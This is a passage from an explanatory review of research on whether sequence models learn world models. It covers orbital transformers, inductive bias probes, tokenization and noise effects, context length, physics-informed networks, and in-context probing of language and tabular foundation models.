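The difference was clearer when Park fine-tuned the network on pairs of tasks. He expected each of the 21 pairs to do as well as the better of its two tasks alone, but pairs that included distance often did worse. He also fitted a linear probe for coordinates to the ordinary cities and applied it to the new Atlantis cities. Its errors were nearly ten times larger when the fine-tuning data had included distances. A network that had Atlantis in its pretraining data placed those cities as accurately as any others, so their location was not the problem.

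Park calls distance a divergent task because networks trained on it alone arranged the cities differently from networks trained on the other tasks. He proposes that the network uses one map to answer questions, but the corrections from some tasks bypass that map and store the new cities elsewhere. He stresses that the evidence is correlational, and he tested only small transformers in an artificial setting.

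Park's experiment added new cities to known tasks, whereas the inductive bias probe adds new tasks to known inputs. The experiment still weakens the inference from a low score to a missing world model, because it shows that a network can have a usable map and fail to use it when learning something new. It also gives some support to testing by adaptation, because a linear probe on the pretrained network would have found the map but not shown that one task would bypass it. The inductive bias probe averages over such differences between its random tasks, so a low score could come from a mixture of tasks that use the state and tasks that don't.

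### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

Three explanations for a low score remain possible. Pretraining may never have supplied the state, fine-tuning may have damaged it, or the network may encode the state but prefer to extrapolate from something else. They lead to different predictions if researchers give the same labels to every method and test on the same inputs:

| Explanation | Frozen layers, 100 labels | Full fine-tuning, 100 labels | Frozen layers, 10,000 labels |
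|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining did not supply the state | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Fine-tuning damages the state | Good | Poor | Good |
| The network encodes the state but does not prefer it | Poor | Poor | Good |

The table assumes that a linear map can recover the state from some layer. Adding the small neural network that Internò and colleagues used in their controls would partly test this assumption, but a more powerful probe is also more likely to learn the task from the labels.

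Low-rank updates would test cases between frozen layers and full fine-tuning. They restrict the change in each weight matrix to the product of two thin matrices, so a rank-8 update to a 768 by 768 matrix has about 12,000 numbers instead of about 590,000. If fine-tuning causes the damage, the score should fall as the rank or the learning rate increases. Internò and colleagues call for research on adaptation methods that protect the pretrained structure in this way.

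Every method also needs a run on a network with random weights, which the original orbital experiments did not include. This comparison matters most for the 10,000-label column, where a linear probe may recover the force even from an untrained network's activations.

Testing at several label budgets is necessary because the scores change so much with the number of labels, and because how quickly they improve can show whether a network encodes the state, as described in the previous section.

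Vafa, Chang and colleagues included randomly initialized networks and several budgets in their Othello tests but never froze the layers. Internò and colleagues froze the layers but did not match the labels or include a network with random weights. Crossing four methods (frozen layers, low-rank updates, output layer first, and full fine-tuning) with two starting points and four budgets gives 32 conditions. With 100 synthetic tasks each, these conditions require 3,200 training runs per network, of which the 800 with frozen layers would take very little compute.

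## How training choices change the law a model implies

A low probe score may mean that the network did not learn the state in pretraining, in which case a different way of pretraining might have taught it. Liu and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure on orbits in three choices that require no knowledge of gravity: the form in which the network receives coordinates, whether its training inputs contain small errors, and how many past positions it can use. They examined the network that Vafa, Chang and colleagues had released and also trained small transformers on simpler orbits.

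### Coordinates as unrelated tokens

The released network receives each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens and represents each token by an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that starts out random. Before training, the embeddings for 1.00 and 1.02 AU are therefore no more alike than those for 1 and 40 AU, and the network has to learn from the orbits which tokens stand for nearby coordinates.

To see how well the model's embeddings captured the tokens' coordinates, Liu and colleagues searched for a single direction along which the tokens line up in order of their coordinates. The best direction had an R² of about 0.86 for both the horizontal and the vertical coordinate, up from about 0 before training. When they plotted a circular orbit using coordinates recovered this way, it broke up into four blurred clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. They call the poor map a "deal breaker", because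 the force depends on distance.

An R² of 0.86 still leaves a large error. The coordinates run from −50 to 50 AU with a standard deviation of 28.9 AU, so the unexplained 14% of the variance means a typical error of 11 AU, or about 750 bins. The network forecasts positions far more accurately than that, so it must locate its tokens in some other way. Liu and colleagues allow that it might store its map nonlinearly. Such a map could still be exact, just as the two hands of a clock fix the time exactly although the time is not a linear function of where their tips are. In a replica of the network, *The Observer Effect in World Models* recovered the force fairly well from a deep layer, which would be hard to explain if the network had no usable information about distance. The embeddings show that binning made the network's task harder, but they are weak evidence that binning caused the failure.

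### How much data the map needs

Liu and colleagues then measured what a good map depends on, using sine waves as a one-dimensional stand-in for orbits. They divided the range of the waves into V bins, trained two-layer transformers on D tokens, and computed R² as before. They varied V from 64 to 1,024 and D from 6,400 to 102,400, and the results closely fit the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33).

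The left side is the share of the variation that the map misses, so lower is better. With 1,024 bins and 10,000 tokens, it is 0.13. Using ten times as much data lowers it to 0.009, and using 128 bins with the original data lowers it to 0.008. Keeping the map equally good when the number of bins doubles requires about 2.2 times as much data. Making the embeddings longer than about eight numbers made little difference.

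However, the formula doesn't explain the released network's error. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it predicts a 1 − R² of about 0.0000001, but the measured value is 0.14, more than a million times larger. By the formula, about 88,000 tokens would have been enough to reach 0.14. The researchers' larger runs, with 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens, also improved much more slowly with more data than the formula predicts.

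Reducing the number of bins to 128 still improved the map greatly in these larger runs. But in the orbital data, 128 bins would each be 0.78 AU wide, twice Mercury's average distance from the Sun, so Liu and colleagues recommend an intermediate number.

### The force signal and the width of a bin

Binning also obscures the effect of gravity from one step to the next. In the stepping rule from the first section, gravity appears in only one term, the acceleration times the square of the time step. Without that term, the planet would move in a straight line.

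For Earth, the acceleration is 39.5 AU per year per year and a week is 0.0192 years, so this term is 0.0145 AU. A bin is 100/7,000 = 0.0143 AU wide, so the Sun's pull shifts Earth's next position by about one bin in a weekly step. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun, so its shift is 27 times smaller. The table shows the shift, in bins, for both time steps in the training data.

| Planet | Weekly steps | Six-month steps |
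|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.0 | Half an orbit, so the rule does not apply |
| Jupiter | 0.04 | 26 |
| Neptune | 0.001 | 0.8 |

If a network estimates the Sun's pull from three successive weekly tokens, rounding each position to a bin gives the estimate a typical error of 0.7 bins, which is nearly as large as the signal for Earth and about 19 times the signal for Jupiter. The pull is easy to see over longer periods, since Jupiter departs from a straight line by one bin after seven weeks and by 50 bins after a year. With weekly tokens, a network therefore gains much more from fitting a curve to many positions than from working out the force at the latest one.

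This cannot be the whole explanation, because half of the training sequences use six-month steps. Assuming circular orbits, the pull shifts the next position by more than one bin for about 3% of the simulated planets at weekly steps, but for about 90% at six-month steps. The network therefore received a clear local signal of the force for most planets in that half of its data, and it still did not extrapolate from the Newtonian state. Vafa, Chang and colleagues found similar results when all sequences had the same interval.

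### Continuous coordinates and noisy inputs

The alternative to binning is to give the network coordinates as ordinary numbers and train it with squared error to output numbers. Neighbouring positions are then similar inputs from the start. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues think this is because errors accumulate in long forecasts.

A network that forecasts 50 steps ahead uses each prediction as input for the next, although it saw only true positions in training. Tokens restrict every output to a valid bin, a limit that continuous outputs lack. In the researchers' test, a network received the first 50 positions of an orbit and generated the next 50. Its early errors were small, but they grew until the predicted planets fell into the star or flew off to infinity.

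Small errors in forecasting a planet's position can grow quickly. Suppose the planet moves in a straight line, and a forecaster predicts each next position as twice the current one minus the previous one. A single error of 0.001 grows to 0.05 after 50 steps. If the forecaster makes a new, independent error of that size at every step, the total error after 50 steps is typically about 0.2.

Liu and colleagues countered this by adding random errors to the training inputs. The network still had to predict the true next position, so it learned to correct for imperfect inputs. The training loss is

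L = Σ |rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀)|²,

where r is a true position, f is the network, each ε is a random draw from a normal distribution, and σ sets the size of the errors. The best forecasts came from an intermediate value, σ = 0.1. The orbits in this test had semi-major axes from 0.5 to 2, in units where GM = 1.

With the best σ for continuous coordinates and the best V for tokens, continuous coordinates gave more accurate forecasts for every amount of training data. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than tokens when there was a lot of data, which fits what Vafa, Chang and colleagues had found. But the researchers apparently added noise only to the continuous networks. Shifting some input tokens to nearby bins might have similarly helped the token networks, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from the coordinates and how much from the noise.

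Noise also affects whether a network benefits from computing forces. In these units, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves 0.2 per step, and the star's pull shifts its next position by 0.04. Random errors of 0.1 in each position hide that shift, much as the bins hide Jupiter's. Extrapolating a straight line from two such positions would typically miss by 0.22 in each coordinate, which is more than the step itself. Using many positions averages out most of the noise, so noisy training should push a network towards fitting the whole curve and away from learning a force law.

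### How many past positions the network can use

Newton's stepping rule needs only the last two positions when the strength of the star's pull is known. Liu and colleagues therefore trained some networks that could see only two positions and compared them with networks that could see up to 100. They then fitted linear probes to the activations at many points in each network and reported the best R² for each quantity:

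| Quantity | Last 2 positions | Last 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force (size and both components) | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Ellipse (both axes, and a vector pointing to the closest approach) | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The researchers conclude that a short context leads to a Newtonian world model and a long one to a Keplerian one. Intermediate contexts gave intermediate results. As the context grew, the ellipse became easier to read and the force harder. (The caption of the corresponding appendix figure states this backwards.) Longer contexts also gave more accurate forecasts, which the researchers attribute to ellipse-fitting being more robust to noise. A developer who chose between these networks by forecast accuracy would therefore choose a Keplerian one.

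The high R² for the two components of the force is weaker evidence than it looks. By the stepping rule, the force on a planet is approximately the next position, minus twice the present one, plus the previous one, all divided by the square of the time step. In the circular orbit from the first section, this gives (0.98007 − 2 + 0.98007)/0.04 = −0.997 for the horizontal component, close to the true value of −1. A linear probe can compute this sum in any network whose activations contain the three positions precisely enough, even if the network found the next position by continuing an ellipse. The size of the force is not a weighted sum of positions, so its high R² is better evidence that the network computes something like 1/r².

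The networks probably don't follow the simple stepping rule either, at least on the tightest orbits. Every simulated orbit starts at its closest point to the star, which can be as near as 0.1. At that distance the force is 100, and multiplying it by the squared time step, 0.04, gives a shift of 4, which is farther than any planet in the data gets from its star. Forecasting such an orbit accurately requires a finer calculation than one force per step. These close approaches also dominate R², because the force there is up to about 1,300 times stronger than at the far end of the widest orbits.

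### Limits of the two-position result

The researchers simulated one planet at a time and fixed GM at 1, so the force depends only on distance and two positions determine all later ones. In the data of Vafa, Chang and colleagues, the star's mass varies tenfold, so a network needs at least a third position to work out how strong the pull is, and many more if rounding obscures the positions. Their sequences also list up to ten planets in turn, so a planet's previous position can be ten entries back. The marker for the time step is at the start of the sequence, outside any short window. A context of two positions would therefore make the original task impossible.

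In his blog post on the paper, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Ziming Liu also considers a hard limit on context undesirable, because some tasks need long-term consistency. He suggests restricting only some of the attention heads (the parts of a transformer that look up earlier inputs) to nearby inputs, or pretraining on more varied tasks, since ellipses work for single planets but fail for chaotic motion, while Newton's laws cover both. He also argues that world models aren't unique. People can predict the path of a ball without solving Newton's equations, and several world models may forecast orbits equally well when that is the only task.

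Liu goes further and writes that the transformer of Vafa, Chang and colleagues was learning a Keplerian world model. The paper's evidence comes from its own small networks with continuous coordinates. For the released network, it reports only the embedding test. It remains open whether the dimensions of the ellipse can be read from that network's activations or influence its predictions.

Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on any of their networks, fine-tune them to predict force, or apply symbolic regression to such predictions. They describe the original result as a failure of the network's internal representations to encode gravity, but Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested the network's predictions after fine-tuning. The improved networks therefore passed a different test from the one the original network failed, and it is unknown whether they would extrapolate according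 to Newton's law on a new task. *The Observer Effect* treats the two lines of work as complementary, since it found that networks with ordinary pretraining already encode the force approximately.

A high probe score on the two-position networks would, by itself, be weak evidence about the effect of pretraining. With the star's mass fixed, the state consists of the planet's position and velocity, and the velocity is roughly the difference between the two input positions divided by the time step. The probe's synthetic tasks are linear functions of the state, so they would be close to linear functions of the four input numbers. Even an untrained network might therefore do well on them after seeing 100 examples.

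A harder test would be to fine-tune the two-position and 100-position networks on labels of the force itself for planets at distances between 1 and 2, then test them at a distance of 3, where the force is 1/9. A network that extrapolates by the inverse-square law should predict this force correctly, but one that has fitted a smooth curve to the labels can't be expected to. An untrained network given the same labels would again serve as the baseline.

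### Training a network to predict its own next state

A short context makes a network rely on the present state by withholding the past. A change in the training objective can encourage the same thing without discarding any input. As noted earlier about Othello, a transformer can reread its whole input at every step, so it does not have to summarise it. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) start from this point in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. Alongside the transformer, they train a small second network to predict the transformer's final activations at the following step from its final activations at the current step and the next token.

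On the row of squares, the second network would receive the transformer's activations after R, R, L, along with the next move, say R, and would have to predict the activations after R, R, L, R. It can't look back at the list of moves, so the activations have to contain whatever it needs to continue, including the current square.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if the transformer predicts the next token perfectly and the second network predicts the next activations perfectly, the activations are a belief state, meaning that they are as useful as the full history for predicting the future. The theorem doesn't require the network to discard anything, though. Activations that stored the complete list of moves would also be a belief state, and two routes to the same square would then still have different activations. Any pressure to give such routes the same activations has to come from the limited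 size of the activations and of the second network.

The tests used the random taxi routes through Manhattan described in the first section. In the table, compression is how often the model allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same state. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions the activations use. The last column shows how often routes remained valid when random legal turns replaced 75% of the model's choices.

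| Training objective | Compression | Effective rank | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85% |
| Next several tokens | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95% |
| Next token and next activations | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95% |
| Perfect world model | 1.00 | – | 100% |

The new objective gave the best compression score, but it was only 0.06 higher than with ordinary training. Longer training may have mattered more. Vafa, Chen and colleagues measured 0.50 after one pass through the same kind of data, while Teoh and colleagues' ordinary transformer reached 0.65 after six, though other training details may also have differed. Predicting several tokens at once reduced the effective rank almost as much as the new objective and made routes just as robust to detours, but it did not improve compression. A network can therefore use fewer directions without treating two routes to the same place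 as equivalent. Teoh and colleagues didn't test planetary orbits or use the inductive bias probe, so it is unclear whether the objective would change how a network extrapolates on a new task.

### Building physics into the network

Researchers had already recovered the law of gravitation from a neural network by building in more of the physics. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, trained on 30 years of NASA data for 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. Their network uses the displacements between the bodies to predict how each one accelerates:

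1. For each pair of bodies, a small neural network computes an interaction vector from their displacement and from one adjustable number per body.
2. The other body in the pair receives the same vector with its direction reversed, as Newton's third law requires.
3. For each body, the model adds up the vectors and divides the sum by the body's number. By Newton's second law, the result is the acceleration if the vectors are forces and the number is a mass.

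Training adjusted the small network and the numbers until the predicted accelerations matched the observed ones. Symbolic regression on the small network then returned a force proportional to M₁M₂/r². The researchers had built in Newton's laws of motion, but the model learned the inverse-square law and the role of the masses from data.

The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average. Replacing the small network with the formula and refitting the masses reduced the error to 1.6%. The estimates were worst for bodies such as Mercury and Venus, which have little effect on the motion of the others. The simulated orbits don't reveal a planet's mass for the same reason.

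Some of their other choices avoided problems that may have affected the orbital transformer. They used the logarithm of the distance and measured errors relative to each true acceleration, so weak pulls counted as much as strong ones. They also added noise to the training inputs, as Liu and colleagues did later. Their data were far more precise. Over their 30-minute time step, the Sun's pull shifts Earth's next position by about 19 kilometres, while one of the transformer's bins is 2.1 million kilometres wide.

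Lemos and colleagues state that they could rediscover the formula only because of the assumptions they had built in. They also trained their network directly on accelerations, which are force divided by mass, while the transformer had to get from positions to forces. Vafa, Chang and colleagues accept that building in such assumptions is promising. However, this design works only for systems of bodies that act on each other in pairs.

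According to Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*, Hamiltonian neural networks preserve conservation laws by learning a single energy function that determines the motion, but free-form sequence models remain popular because they are more flexible. The paper's experiments show a drawback of that flexibility. A model trained to generate paths through a maze solved the maze, but its paths tended to be longer than those in the training data. Small detours hardly affect the training loss, but they add to the distance travelled. The researchers reduced such deviations from the training data by changing the coordinates in which the model learns. Small errors also matter for orbits. An error of half a bin barely affects a forecast but is half as large as the weekly effect of the Sun's pull on Earth.

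Milder assumptions bring smaller gains. *Predicting Cable Dynamics with Physical Attention Bias* (2026) adjusts the attention in a network that simulates moving cables to reflect the cable's physics. This lowered the error by 15% when attention was the only link between distant segments. When the network also passed information directly between neighbouring segments, the gain was at most 9%, which is within the variation between test runs. Adding attention across the whole cable to a network that had linked only neighbouring segments lowered the error by 65–68%. This fits Liu's suggestion that a network needs both local and global connections, but the experiment measured only forecast accuracy, which, as the orbital transformer shows, can reveal little about the law a network would apply to a new task.

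## Probing by prompt when a model cannot be fine-tuned

Fine-tuning requires access to a model's weights, which the developers of the largest language models usually keep private. Researchers can still adapt such a model in context by putting labelled examples in the prompt, which also avoids any damage from changing its weights.

### The same formulas with the dataset in the prompt

The mathematics of the probe stays the same, because Vafa, Chang and colleagues' definition of a foundation model includes a language model with the dataset in its prompt. For the row of five squares, an analyst would write out 100 labelled sequences, add one unlabelled sequence, and ask for its label. The analyst would then compute R-IB and D-IB from the answers as before.

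Each question has to include the whole dataset, so the probe requires a lot of text. With 100 datasets and 2,000 held-out inputs, there are 200,000 questions. On the row of squares, each prompt would contain about 5,000 moves, for a total of a billion. In the orbital probe, each example is a moment in a trajectory, with about 500 earlier positions on average. If each of a position's two coordinates takes four tokens, one example takes 4,000 tokens and 100 examples take 400,000. The full probe would take 80 billion tokens, four times the size of the orbital transformer's training set. Vafa, Chang and colleagues did not run the full probe on language models because it would have needed so many long queries.

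An analyst can use fewer prompts by putting many held-out inputs in each one, but the model's later answers can then depend on its earlier ones. A model that tends to repeat its previous answer would get a higher R-IB and a lower D-IB than if it answered each input in a separate prompt.

Language models normally sample each token from a probability distribution, which also affects the score. Suppose a model gives probability 0.9 to the right label for every sequence. Two sampled answers for the same square then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which rescales to an R-IB of 0.64. Taking the more probable label each time gives the same model an R-IB of 1.

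### Three language models and unnamed forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues ran a smaller test on three language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 450 positions from each of five solar systems and gave ten force magnitudes as labelled examples, with no hint in the prompt that the labels were forces. The models had to predict the missing values. The researchers then ran symbolic regression on the predictions, as they had for the orbital transformer, and did not recover Newton's law for any of the three models.

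This was a small version of the force experiment, not the inductive bias probe, which averages over many synthetic tasks. The developers have since replaced all three models, so the result describes the language models of 2025.

If each of the five systems has one planet, there are only five combinations of planet mass and star mass to fit a formula to. In the orbital transformer's training data, planet masses vary 10,000-fold and star masses only tenfold. If the five systems came from those distributions, a formula that ignored the star's mass could fit them almost as well as Newton's law.

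Within one system, the masses are constant and the distance may hardly change. Jupiter's distance from the Sun varies by about 5% either way, and over that range a straight line stays within 1% of the inverse-square curve. A model that only interpolated between labels would predict the other forces on Jupiter well, so its predictions would be little evidence of the law behind them.

### Guessing what the numbers mean

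Newton's law appears many times in a language model's training text, but to use it in this test, the model must first infer that the unnamed numbers are forces. Numbers listed next to positions could also be speeds, energies, temperatures or the output of an invented function, so a model may fail because it does not recognise the task.

A model can use the labels to check a guess. Suppose they are 0.0400, 0.0256 and 0.0178 at distances of 1, 1.25 and 1.5. Multiplying each by the squared distance gives 0.040 every time, so a model that thinks of an inverse-square law can confirm it. But this doesn't establish that the numbers are forces. A planet's angular speed is also proportional to 1/r², by Kepler's second law, and so is the star's brightness as seen from the planet. A model that mistook the labels for either quantity would still predict the rest of the orbit correctly. The three interpretations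 lead to different predictions only for a system without labels, where the model would need to know the masses.

The recognition problem is not a flaw if the test is meant to measure inductive bias. A physicist who saw a planet's path with unexplained numbers beside it would probably try force as an explanation early on. A model that tries something else has a weaker bias towards Newtonian mechanics, even if it can recite the law. But failing the test is much weaker evidence that the model cannot apply the law when someone asks for a force.

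Three changes to the prompt would help to locate the failure:

- State that the labels are gravitational forces. If the predictions then follow Newton's law, the model's difficulty was in recognising the task.
- Also give the distance from the star at every position. This removes the geometry and leaves only the formula and the arithmetic.
- Leave the labels unnamed, but generate them from a force that falls with the cube of the distance. A model that recalled Newton's law without checking it against the labels would get these wrong, and a model that fitted the labels would get them right.

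### What the orbital result says about language models

Some accounts apply the orbital result to AI models in general. MIT titled its article about the research *Can large language models figure out the real world?* The Algorithmic Bridge ran the headline "AI Models Are Not Ready to Make Scientific Discoveries". Leo AI's *AI for Engineering Knowledge Management* warns mechanical engineers that designs based only on generic AI models could look correct in simulation but fail in use. It then recommends physics-aware models, including the company's own product.

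The Algorithmic Bridge article is more careful than its headline. It notes that the main experiments used a transformer with 109 million parameters, while the largest language models have an estimated one to two trillion, about 10,000 times as many. A larger model might succeed where this one failed. The test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is only weak evidence against that, because these models may not have recognised the task.

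The models differ even more in training data than in size. The orbital transformer received only coordinates and a marker for the time step, so nothing in its pretraining rewarded it for computing a force. Language models train on text that includes worked physics problems, and a model that can calculate a force will better predict the next token of a solution that ends with that force. The orbital result therefore doesn't show what a network learns from text about forces.

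The result weakens the common argument that language models could not predict text so well without a sound model of the world it describes, because the orbital transformer predicts orbits well without a sound model of the mechanics behind them.

### Recovering a prior from a chain of guesses

In Bayesian terms, a learner's inductive bias is its prior, the probability it gives to each hypothesis before seeing any data. Psychologists estimate people's priors with iterated learning, in which each guess generates the data for the next. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) applied this method to GPT-4 without changing the model's weights.

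A coin example shows why the method can work. Suppose a learner believes that 80% of coins are ordinary and 20% have two heads. It sees one toss and guesses which kind the coin is by sampling from its updated probabilities. The experimenter then tosses a coin of the guessed kind and shows the result to the learner, which guesses again.

- After tails, the coin must be ordinary.
- After heads, the two hypotheses have weights 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the learner guesses "two-headed" a third of the time.

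Suppose the chain starts with a two-headed coin. The chance that the learner guesses "two-headed" is 33% in the first round, 22% in the second and 20.4% in the third. It settles at 20%, the learner's prior, and would do so whichever coin the chain started with.

This depends on how the learner chooses its guesses. If it always picked the more probable hypothesis, it would answer "ordinary" after both heads and tails, and the experimenter would conclude that it gives two-headed coins no probability. Zhu and Griffiths set GPT-4's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens, to 1 so that its answers would resemble draws from its beliefs. They also assumed that a language model's use of examples in a prompt approximates Bayesian inference, citing other work in support.

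Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each question. For one question, GPT-4 received the current age of a randomly chosen man and predicted how long he would live. The next prompt gave an age drawn at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan. Other questions concerned the running times of films, the baking times of cakes and the strength of causes. GPT-4's priors for causal strength looked similar to people's in earlier experiments, but the researchers could compare the two only by eye, because the human results were available only as plots.

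They also checked whether the recovered priors predicted GPT-4's other judgements about causes. For causes that produce an effect, a Bayesian model with the recovered prior had a typical error of 0.19, against 0.21 for one that treated all strengths as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, the model with the recovered prior had a slightly higher error (0.27 against 0.26), but its predictions correlated better with GPT-4's answers (0.79 against 0.72). These results are modest evidence that the method found the prior GPT-4 uses.

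The coin-flip question shows the method's weakness more clearly. GPT-4 saw ten coin flips and estimated how many of another 100 would land heads, and that estimate set the probability of heads for the next ten flips. The estimates drifted towards 0 and 1, as people's do, and Zhu and Griffiths read this as a prior that favours heavily biased coins. But a learner that repeated the share of heads it had just seen would drift in the same way. Once all ten flips in a round were heads, it would estimate 100%, and every later flip would be heads. More than half of such chains would get stuck at 0 or 1 within 12 rounds. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) returns to this task and proposes a method for telling whether a language model samples its answers or chooses them deterministically.

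*AutoElicit* (2024) takes a more direct approach. It specifies a type of formula in the prompt, such as a linear one, collects the language model's predictions for many inputs, and finds the parameters that best reproduce them. Repeating this gives a distribution over the parameters to compare with the prior that the model states when asked. A large fitting error indicates that the model isn't using the specified type of formula.

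Neither method can replace the inductive bias probe, because both describe a model's beliefs about a question the researcher has put into words. They avoid the recognition problem, since the prompt specifies that GPT-4 is estimating a lifespan. But they don't show whether a model would use a planet's state when the prompt doesn't mention planets.

### Models that complete tables

A tabular foundation model takes a table in which some rows have known answers and others don't, and predicts the missing answers in a single pass, with its weights fixed. This meets the definition of a foundation model that the inductive bias probe uses. Developers pretrain most of these models on artificial tables, in which a random network of causes generates each column and adds independent noise. This training makes the models approximate Bayesian prediction with those tables as the prior.

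In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?*, Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues (2026) examined what such priors contain. They generated data from 316 physical equations and tested four tabular models against six conventional methods that learn each table from scratch. They gave each model 50, 200 or 2,000 rows, with noise of 0%, 1% or 10%. The 2,000 test rows came either from the same input range or from a surrounding region that extended twice as far from the centre.

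#### Accuracy inside and outside the data

The tabular models performed best overall, and tuning the conventional methods did not change that. The best of them, TabPFN-3, kept a narrow lead even outside the training range with 2,000 rows. Its average rank there was 8.47 out of 26 model settings, against 9.85 for a tuned Gaussian process, a classical method that fits smooth curves. But ranks don't measure the size of the errors, and Tenachi and colleagues describe the models as converging on a common failure outside the range.

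They also checked whether the two models trained on real tables had already seen the equations. None of the equations was listed in either training set, and the models did not do noticeably better on datasets from their own training sets. This comparison would not have detected an advantage of less than about one rank.

Another test used a damped oscillator, whose swings gradually die down. The models received 200 exact measurements up to time 2 and had to continue the curve to time 6. All four reproduced the oscillation where they had data but stopped reproducing it soon afterwards.

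| Model | Pretraining tables | Predictions after the last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Artificial | Settle near the resting position |
| TabICLv2 | Artificial | Settle near the resting position, with wave-like bands in the predicted probabilities |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | Artificial and real | Settle to a constant |
| TabDPT | Real | Continue the oscillation for about a quarter of a period, then flatten |

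To test whether the bands in TabICLv2's predictions followed the true oscillation, the researchers shifted the true curve to 201 positions in time and measured how much of the predicted probability fell on each version. The unshifted curve ranked 98th, about what we would expect by chance, so the bands did not follow the oscillation.

*Do Tabular Foundation Models Learn Rules or Memorize Exemplars?* applies the rival-rules approach described earlier to this kind of model. It tests six tabular models in settings that distinguish following a rule from interpolating between examples.

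#### Uncertainty that does not shrink

A physical law without noise has only one right answer for each input, so a model's uncertainty should shrink along with its errors. Tenachi and colleagues measured the share of true values that fell within each model's 80% prediction interval, which should be 80%. With 10% noise, it was about 80%. Without noise, it rose towards 100% as the models saw more rows, and for the two TabPFN models it was close to 100% from 200 rows. For example, if a model's errors are around 0.001 but its interval always extends at least 0.005 on either side, nearly every true value falls inside.

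A prior in which every quantity is noisy would produce this effect. But TabICLv2, which was also trained on artificial noisy tables, showed it only mildly, so Tenachi and colleagues suggest that how the models compute their intervals may contribute.

#### Physical units

The researchers also tested whether the models benefit from the constraints that units place on a law. Newton's formula has four inputs: G, the two masses and the distance. The units require any law for a force in terms of these four to have the form

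F = (Gm₁²/r²) × g(m₂/m₁),

where g is some function of the mass ratio. A learner that used the units would only have to find g, a function of one number, and in Newton's case g(x) = x. Tenachi and colleagues counted how many such ratios the inputs of each equation allow. The models' errors depended on the number of columns, and the number of ratios added little for most of them. TabPFN-3 had its largest lead on the 26 equations that units determine completely, up to a constant, but these are all simple products of powers, which may be easier for other reasons.

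The models receive numbers without units, so this test has the same difficulty as the language-model prompts, which leave the forces unnamed. A model could use the constraint only if it guessed the units from the numbers.

Tenachi and colleagues compared errors, but the full inductive bias probe would be practical here, since one pass gives the predictions for a whole table. For the force law, the postulated state would be the pair (Gm₁²/r², m₂/m₁). The inputs (G, m₁, m₂, r) = (1, 1, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 4, 2) share the state (1, 2). For each synthetic table, the analyst would choose a random function g of the state and check whether the model predicts the same value for both rows.
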